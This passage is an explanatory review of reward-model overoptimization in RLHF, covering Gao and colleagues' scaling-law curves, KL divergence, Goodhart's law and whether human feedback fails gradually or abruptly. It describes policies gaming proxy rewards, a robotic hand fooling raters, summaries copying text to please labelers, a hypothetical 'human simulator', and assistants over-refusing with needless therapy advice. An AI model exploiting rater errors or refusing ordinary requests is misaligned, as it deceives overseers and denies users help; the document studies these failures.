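# Reward-model overoptimization curves and whether human feedback fails gradually or abruptly

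## Reward models, optimization pressure and two meanings of gradual

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on human preferences. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve up to a point, after which they get worse even though the score keeps rising.

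Simple formulas fit this rise and fall well, and some people take the smooth curves as a sign that human feedback fails gradually, leaving time to notice and stop. Others expect it to fail abruptly once models are capable enough, and say the curves do not test this. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "gradual", which can describe two different experiments.

### Training on human feedback

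Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimizing the policy. The policy is the system that picks the outputs, in this case the language model. A well-documented example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

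1. **People compare answers.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the answers. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons. (Before this, contractors had written good answers by hand, and GPT-3 had learned to imitate them. That gave the project its starting policy.)

2. **A reward model learns to predict the comparisons.** It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Training minimizes −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)), averaged over the comparisons, where σ is the logistic function. The difference between two scores then stands for the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.

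3. **The policy trains against the reward model.** The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read these answers. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, precisely to limit overoptimization.

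The procedure worked. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Developers still use the procedure, but according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they now also train on rewards that can be checked explicitly.

The policy trains against the proxy reward, a score that stands in for something else and can go wrong in two places.

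### Reward-model error and rater error

The reward model may mispredict a rater's choices. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. The raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

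However, most of the comparison data came from policies that had not yet trained against a reward model. Optimization selects for answers with unusually high scores, including those that score high by mistake. A reward model can be right on average but badly wrong about the answers it scores highest. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning proxy reward, even on new prompts, but proxy reward is not quite the same as the goal.

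The rater may also be wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns human approval, so the policy can exploit the difference between "what is good and what is evaluated positively". They cite a robotic hand that people trained to grasp an object while watching flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked to the raters as though it was reaching for the object. They also cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors. The rater is also often not the person who made the request, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors could misread what a user had meant.

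More data or a bigger reward model reduces reward-model error but not rater error, since a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would reproduce all their mistakes.

How much a reward model's errors matter depends on where they are. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one speaker argues that a reward model slightly off everywhere would be fine, and that the danger lies in regions where human ratings are wildly off. The other objects that a measure can fail without such large errors. For example, at 20 he tried to maximize the pages he read per day and drifted to lighter books. He still agrees that the dangerous failures are the ones where the measure is far from the truth.

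Experiments on overoptimization usually isolate reward-model error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the best-known curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced the human rater with a large reward model and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the truth. The same model supplied the training labels and the final evaluation, so the setup excluded rater error by design. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

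### KL divergence and best-of-n

To draw a curve of gold reward, researchers need something for the horizontal axis: a measure of how hard they have pushed a policy toward high proxy reward. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), over answers y drawn from π.

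The KL divergence between the two policies is zero when they behave identically, and it grows as π comes to favour answers that π₀ would rarely have given. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple example, in which someone draws answers from the starting policy until one lands in an approved set. The KL divergence is then minus the log of the probability that a single draw lands in that set. If that probability is one in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

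Gao and colleagues plot their results against d = √KL. They treat KL divergence as a squared distance, so d is a distance.

The simplest way to apply pressure involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the top scorer survives. The standard formula for its KL divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking every possible answer by proxy reward and giving each a position u between 0 and 1, so that an ordinary draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The highest of n draws then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

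| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Going from 10 draws to 60,000 takes 6,000 times as much compute but increases the KL divergence only about sevenfold, so best-of-n applies optimization pressure gently. OpenAI reported that in its work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats of KL divergence before the true objective began to fall.

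The formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample to exactness is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most pick the better output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same bound by a more general route. The bound is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats, which is a fair assumption for paragraphs of free text but not for yes-or-no answers.

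KL divergence has a more serious limitation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n does for similar gains or losses in score, and they warn against using it to compare the two methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL divergence without changing either score. A small, well-aimed change can also transform behaviour while adding very little KL divergence. The measure is therefore useful within a single method, but a low value doesn't guarantee that little has changed.

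### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Several different things can cause the collapse. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four, and illustrates each with basketball players and their height.

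- **Regressional.** The measure is the goal plus some noise, and selecting on the measure also selects on the noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who may be much shorter.
- **Extremal.** The measure tracked the goal over the ordinary range, and selection leaves that range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
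- **Causal.** The measure and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with other aims learns what the measure is and games it. Hopeful players lie about their height.

Gao and colleagues discuss how all four types of Goodhart's law apply to reward models. Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the scores. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps, which is extremal Goodhart. If length went with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer raises its score without improving its quality, which is causal Goodhart. Adversarial Goodhart would be a policy actively manipulating the reward model or the rater.

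The adversarial case can arise even if the policy starts with no hostile aims. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) includes as an example the supposed cobra bounty of colonial India, where people bred snakes to collect a reward for dead ones. The authorities had created the breeders' motive by offering the money. RLHF looks more like the bounty than like the lying athlete, because the developers create the incentive for manipulation by supplying the reward.

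The four kinds differ in severity. Regressional error on its own makes gains smaller than the measure predicts, but Garrabrant notes that the option with the highest score is still the best bet. Quality falls only when one of the other kinds is present. It is less clear which of them should cause a sudden failure. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as involving "a sharp change in behavior as the system is scaled up", yet Gao and colleagues attribute the smooth decline in their own curves mainly to extremal Goodhart. Knowing which kind is present is therefore not enough to predict whether the failure will be gradual.

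### Two axes

Failure can be gradual in two senses. It is gradual with optimization pressure if gold reward declines without a jump as one policy is pushed harder toward high proxy reward, by raising n or by training for longer. It is gradual with policy capability if results worsen without a jump across a series of policies trained on the same kind of feedback, each able to represent and plan more than the last.

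Neither result implies the other. A steel bar at room temperature stretches steadily as the load on it grows, and an engineer can plot the stretching as a smooth curve. But the same steel will snap with hardly any stretching if it is cold enough, and the engineer has to vary the temperature to find this out, because the curve doesn't show it.

Best-of-n sampling separates optimization pressure from capability, because drawing more answers applies more pressure without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning can increase both at once, since a longer run applies more pressure and may also give the policy new abilities. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied capability, counting training time as one form of it, alongside model size, finer control over actions and clearer observations. In some cases they found phase transitions, thresholds at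 which behaviour changed qualitatively and true reward dropped sharply.

The threshold claim is about what happens along the capability axis. On this view, human feedback works tolerably well while a policy is too weak to model its raters effectively, that is, to use a representation of them to predict which outputs they will score highest. Once a policy can do this, it could find the outputs that raters wrongly approve of, and true quality would fall abruptly.

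The idea that human feedback fails abruptly draws on *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the twentieth item, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings will predict the errors too. He does not describe a threshold for failure in that item. The idea of sudden failure comes from neighbouring items, where he argues that some problems stay hidden until a system is highly capable and that many may then appear at nearly the same time.

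A weak policy under rising optimization pressure could produce the same smooth curve whether the threshold claim is true or false. If the claim is true, the policy stays below the threshold for the whole experiment. A test therefore has to compare policies of different capability. It also needs raters whose judgments can be wrong, so a gold reward that is correct by definition cannot stand in for them. A sudden drop would confirm the claim only if rater modelling caused it.

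## The 2022 experiment that produced the curves

Researchers had often seen a policy get worse as its proxy reward rose, but they had not measured the effect carefully because human judgments cost too much. Neighbouring points on a curve differ only slightly, so measuring each one precisely takes many comparisons, and fitting a formula takes many points. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a gold model, which could score as many answers as the experiment needed.

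### A reward model in the rater's place

The experiment copied the InstructGPT setup and used GPT-3 models as both policies and reward models. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on real human comparisons.

1. **Labelling.** A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. In each pair, the answer with the higher gold reward counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them back for testing.
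2. **Training the proxies.** They trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000 comparisons. Two even smaller models did barely better than chance and fell off the trend, so the researchers excluded them.
3. **Optimizing.** They pushed a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, toward high proxy reward by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

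These labels were much more consistent than human ones, because the gold model always gives the higher score to the same answer in a pair, whereas the InstructGPT raters often disagreed. The researchers also tried drawing the labels at random, but this made the results noisier.

They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of PPO runs, so nothing explicitly kept the policy near its starting point.

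Best-of-n would be very expensive if every estimate at n = 1,000 needed a thousand fresh answers. The researchers used a cheaper method, which OpenAI describes in *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Draw N answers once and rank them by proxy reward, from 1 (worst) to N (best). Then consider every possible subset of n answers. The answer ranked i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which happens in this fraction of cases:

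C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these fractions as weights gives the expected gold reward at n. The same batch of answers serves for every n up to N.

### The two formulas

For best-of-n, the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold reward climbs and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

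For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at d = α/2β, where the gold reward peaks at α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gold reward returns to its starting value at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its value there is βd. The curve returns to its starting value at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak.

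The coefficients in this table are invented to show the arithmetic and do not come from the paper.

| | Best-of-n (α = 0.6, β = 0.15) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| d at the return to zero | 4.0 | 20.1 |
| KL divergence at the return to zero | 16 nats | 403 nats |

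With these numbers, best-of-n peaks at about 150 draws per prompt. It would still keep two thirds of its peak gain at 60,000 draws, and would lose all of it only at about 24 million. An experimenter using best-of-n is likely to run out of compute long before the gain disappears.

The loss is gradual in both formulas, with no jump, but it has no limit. Both formulas go to minus infinity as d grows, which Gao and colleagues describe as an unbounded loss of utility.

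The reinforcement learning formula is also wrong near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep climb. The researchers tried two replacements without this defect. Using log(1 + d) made the extrapolations substantially worse. A power law, R = d(α − βd^γ), needed a third constant, and γ was small in the best fits, which makes it close to the logarithmic formula. The researchers chose the formulas by trial and error and had no theory that predicted them. Later researchers have proposed explanations for the shape.

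### How well the formulas predicted

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This extrapolation covered a 60-fold increase in compute, but it was fairly short along the plot's axis, where d goes from 2.4 to 3.2.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues say in the 2023 version of their paper that they chose it after seeing the whole data set. They then fitted the constants to the low-KL part of each curve and checked the extrapolation to the rest, which tests the constants but not the choice of formula.

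The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d, but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it. The proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward peaks, which makes the failure harder to notice in time, because developers in a real training run watch the proxy reward and have no gold reward to plot. The decline was easy to see in this experiment because the researchers could query the gold model at every point. Developers training a product would have to keep collecting human judgments, and would need many of them to detect a slow decline.

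The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. The paper includes the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Winning answer, in short | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
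| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As more answers are drawn for the question, the proxy reward of the selected answer never falls, while its gold reward fluctuates. Ten draws are enough to select the right answer, but with a hundred, the answer with the highest proxy reward is a tornado. Gao and colleagues note that results for single questions do not follow the clean trend of the average.

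Best-of-n would smooth out a sudden drop in gold reward even on a single prompt, provided the results are averaged over repeated draws. Suppose an answer has gold reward 0 if it is in the top thousandth by proxy reward and 1 otherwise, which is as abrupt as a failure can be. The chance that none of n draws lands in the top thousandth is 0.999ⁿ, so the expected gold reward is 0.9 at about 105 draws and 0.1 at about 2,300. On a plot against d, that decline stretches from 1.9 to 2.6. It would still be steeper than the curves in the paper, so the good fit is some evidence against sudden drops that occur at the same place on most prompts. But the best-of-n averages could not have shown a sudden drop, whatever the reward model was like.

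### Larger reward models and more comparisons

The researchers varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across all sizes and change only β, which fell as the proxy grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimization.

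In reinforcement learning, small changes in β shift the peak substantially, because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location. In the invented example above, cutting β from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 15.6 and raises it from 0.74 to 1.25. But β cannot keep falling with the logarithm of size indefinitely, because it would reach zero at some finite size, and the formula would then have no peak.

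Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. The fraction is never negative, which is why regressional Goodhart alone cannot make the gold reward fall. The researchers therefore read it off the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward, and assign most of β to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, the fall in β means that larger reward models hold up better on unfamiliar answers.

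Leo Gao announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, where one commenter doubted that the effects separate so neatly. The reply was that at least some of the regressional part separates cleanly, but "the rest is a bit blurry". That seems right, and the formulas fit whether or not the interpretation of their constants is correct.

More comparisons also helped, though the constants followed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that point, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The researchers proposed no explicit law for the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) try to supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

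One possible explanation was that the small data sets allowed too few training steps. To check this, the researchers trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. A model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The three extra passes lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Repeating the same comparisons therefore could not replace adding new ones.

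The experiment did show a fairly sharp threshold in the amount of data a reward model needs to learn anything useful. This is different from a good reward model failing when a policy is optimized against it. Larger reward models did not need much less data than small ones to cross the threshold. The researchers were unsure of this result, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of this setup.

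### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested the kind of KL penalty that Ouyang and colleagues had used. They ran PPO with penalties of various strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The curves of gold reward against KL divergence overlapped. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower KL divergence but did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, so stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment would have done equally well.

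At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between the score a policy earned and its quality. The researchers therefore turned the penalty off in their other experiments.

A commenter on the forum found this shocking, because two policies with the same gold reward but different proxy rewards must be different policies that the gold model happens to score equally. The authors' reply was a guess that runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and the extra steps may "do something weird", perhaps by exploiting the proxy further.

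This is the least secure result in the paper. In forum replies, the researchers said that they judged the curves equivalent because they overlap, and that they are less confident in this finding than in the others. The effect did not appear in some other training settings, although it did reappear in other environments. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so a run without the explicit penalty is still restrained. The paper does not explain why this built-in limit seems to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

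### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers often collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model before optimizing further. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this should help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance d. The second assumption has some support, because in their runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and d therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

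Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Over the same distance d, k rounds yield βd log k more gold reward than a single round. With the invented coefficients from the table and d = 10, one round yields a gold reward of 0.70 and four rounds yield 2.08. Only the β part of the loss shrinks, so fresh feedback would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

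Taken literally, the formula overstates the benefit of more rounds. It puts the peak k times further out and k times higher, as if the best possible single round were repeated k times. It also implies that more rounds always help, even over a fixed distance. The researchers say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, because their law should fail at very short distances, and that they do not know what that number is.

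In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) later found that overoptimization shrinks from round to round, but the gains level off after about three rounds. They also found that policies carried over from one round to the next often recover poorly from earlier overoptimization.

### The comparison of two policy sizes

The experiments described so far varied the reward model, the data or the optimization pressure. The threshold claim is about the policy's capability, which only one part of the paper addresses. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against a 12-million-parameter proxy. They saw similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

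The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and, unsurprisingly, gained less from optimization, since it had less to learn. The researchers had also expected it to overoptimize faster, but both policies reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence. In best-of-n, the formula for KL divergence depends only on n, so both policies started getting worse at about the same number of draws. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which the researchers treat as a measure of how far a policy exploits the proxy, was also almost the same for both. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence than the smaller one.

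The researchers offer a hypothesis, which draws on work by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. When a policy trains with a KL penalty of strength λ, the best it can do is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ),

where π₀ is the starting policy and r is the proxy reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If training approximates this update, a larger policy may simply bring a better prior, that is, a more accurate model of how people write answers. It would not press any harder on the reward model.

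The hypothesis is plausible, but the formula applies to runs with a penalty, and the policy-size runs had none. To apply it to them, the researchers rely on their finding that a penalty is equivalent to stopping early, which is the finding they trust least.

The comparison is some evidence that failure is gradual. The policies were 100 and 500 times the size of the smaller proxy, and making the policy five times larger did not cause a collapse or even a noticeable shift in the peak. If larger policies automatically got better at exploiting reward models, some sign should have appeared.

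But with only two policy sizes, the experiment can rule out a collapse between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters in this setup, not one above that range. The larger policy was also no bigger than the gold model that stood in for its rater, so the experiment never tested a policy against a much weaker rater. The best-of-n comparison is even weaker evidence, because sampling does not change a policy and only the PPO runs could have taught one to model its rater.

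In the forum post, leogao calls the finding about policy size "very preliminary evidence" and limits it to "our scales", and the paper lists a closer study of policy size as future work. Wolf and colleagues nevertheless cite the finding as part of their reason for using a policy of only 410 million parameters. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, have since tested four policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

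### The limits that the authors state

On the forum, a commenter asked why the researchers had used KL divergence, which is not a true distance. The reply was that earlier work had used it, that it limits how much a policy's output probabilities can change, and that the analysis doesn't need a true distance. Because KL divergence is a poor guide for comparing methods, Gao and colleagues also plot the results against the proxy reward, and there best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, then reaches a higher peak. The difference between the two formulas therefore probably reflects, at least in part, how the methods use up KL divergence, and it is poor evidence that one method is safer.

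The synthetic setup also understates the problem. The proxy and the gold model have the same architecture and other similarities, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which do not appear as differences between their scores. In the 2023 version, Gao and colleagues say the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This may explain some of the apparent robustness of the largest proxies. The experiments also used a single environment, although the researchers report visually similar results in WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser.

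The main limitation is still that the experiment excludes rater error. In the forum post, leogao says that the mismatch between labels and human intent "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the right objective. In the riddle example, the gold model gave the right answer, the sponge, 0.48 and a wrong answer, the pothole, 0.55. Treating the gold reward as the truth therefore means counting a move from the right answer to the wrong one as an improvement.

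Another commenter suggested that regularization, which favours simpler reward models, might be a general remedy. The reply was that it would probably help a lot but would fail if the simplest rule consistent with the training data is a bad one. One example was a "human simulator", a system that learns to report what a person would believe instead of what is true. This is close to rater modelling, which the 2022 experiment was not built to detect.

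In the 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues wrote that they did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". This was a reasonable judgment about GPT-3 models of up to 6 billion parameters, though the researchers did not test for such strategies. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would become capable enough, warned that their scaling laws might then break down, and advised caution in extrapolating from them. The 2023 version omits the passage on adversarial Goodhart but keeps a sentence from the list of future work, which says that adversarial Goodhart may be "associated with phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper".

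## Repetitions with other algorithms, models and human judges

The 2022 experiment found that gold reward rises and then falls, that simple formulas fit the curve, that larger reward models withstand more optimization, and that a larger policy makes little difference. Other researchers have often seen the rise and fall. They have tested the formulas and the effect of reward-model size less often, and they have hardly tested the effect of policy size, which matters most for the threshold claim.

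This section starts with two of the most useful studies because people judged their results. Both came before the 2022 paper, so they are not repetitions of it.

### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts. They followed the same three steps as InstructGPT, with hired labelers comparing pairs of summaries. To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, they trained a range of policies against an early one with 1.3 billion parameters, changing only the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written themselves.

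Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, the labelers' preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

The researchers' two final policies had moved 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. One of the overoptimized policies had moved about 250 nats, roughly four times as far when measured by d. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with a plea for help. The same policy made much the same accusations, in similar wording, against an employee, a roommate and a would-be gymnast. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

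The rise and fall does not depend on using a model as the judge. The researchers did not fit a formula to the curve, and they varied optimization pressure rather than policy size.

This experiment does not test rater error either, even though people judged the summaries. The same labeling operation supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts, so a summary that fooled the labelers would have counted as a good one. The policy had found text that the reward model overrated but people could see was bad. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This suggests that the labeling was not careless, but it can't reveal mistakes that both groups make.

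They had good reason to check, because in an earlier project that included the same task, labelers had preferred summaries that copied text from the post, and the policy came to copy heavily. The labelers rated its summaries as good, but the researchers found them fairly poor. The labelers were in error, and a curve based on their ratings would have shown the copying as a success.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws, which is about 6.6 nats. They compared three learned reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by any of the reward models. Overoptimization therefore also occurs with metrics that aren't learned, and a better proxy delays it.

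They also found that best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, although PPO had reached a higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found much the same with a gold model.

### Dialogue, with crowdworkers and a second reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained conversational models with up to 52 billion parameters. They saved snapshots of a policy during training and had crowdworkers talk to two snapshots at once, choosing the better reply at every turn. They calculated Elo ratings, as used in chess, from these choices and compared them with the ratings the reward model predicted.

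The crowdworkers' ratings improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Part of this gap was unrelated to overoptimization. The prediction was based on single replies added to conversations that other models had written, whereas the snapshots wrote every reply in the crowdworkers' test. A significant part of the gap disappeared when the researchers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' actual conversations. Errors in the reward model could explain some of the rest. This agrees with the 2022 finding that proxy reward overstates progress, but the researchers did not report a decline in the crowdworkers' ratings.

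Bai and colleagues had met a more obvious case of overoptimization earlier in the project. Many of their policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling a mildly displeased user to seek therapy. They trace this to how they collected data on harmful requests. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what a very good reply looks like. Flat refusals were easy for the policies to learn and scored extremely well.

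The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The policy was therefore overoptimized for harmlessness and probably underoptimized for helpfulness. A single curve averaged over both kinds of prompt could easily hide this difference.

Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper method than asking people. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized policies against the first and scored them with the second. They used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The scores from the two reward models were close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher than the second's.

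The researchers describe this as a gradual loss of robustness at higher scores. They also found that larger reward models were more robust, a trend Gao and colleagues later expressed through β. In one set of runs, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. The runs with small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter model. This setup is close to the 2022 design, which used a small model as the proxy and a larger one as the ground truth.

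However, a second reward model is a lenient test, because it was trained on the same kind of comparisons as the first and probably makes many of the same errors. Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive for this reason.

Their paper also helps explain why d is a sensible horizontal axis. For much of training, proxy reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL divergence. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount δ. KL divergence is zero at the starting policy and cannot be negative, so it grows like δ². Reward is generally not at a maximum there, so it grows like δ. Reward should then rise in proportion to √KL, at least while the change is small.

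This argument supports a curve that begins as a straight line, as the 2022 formula for best-of-n does, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning begins with an infinite slope. Bai and colleagues conjectured that a policy on the straight part is only concentrating on things it could already do, and that leaving the line might mean it is learning something new. They hoped that making training more predictable would help researchers notice unexpected behaviour. That would be useful if failure is abrupt, but they did not show that a departure from the line gives any warning of it.

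### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength λ, which Gao and colleagues used in their hypothesis about policy size, and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = λ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + c.

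The constant c is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two answers. Substituting this into the usual reward-model loss gives

−log σ( λ log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − λ log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ).

The policy now serves as its own reward model, so there is no separate proxy reward to optimize, and it is not obvious that overoptimization should still happen.

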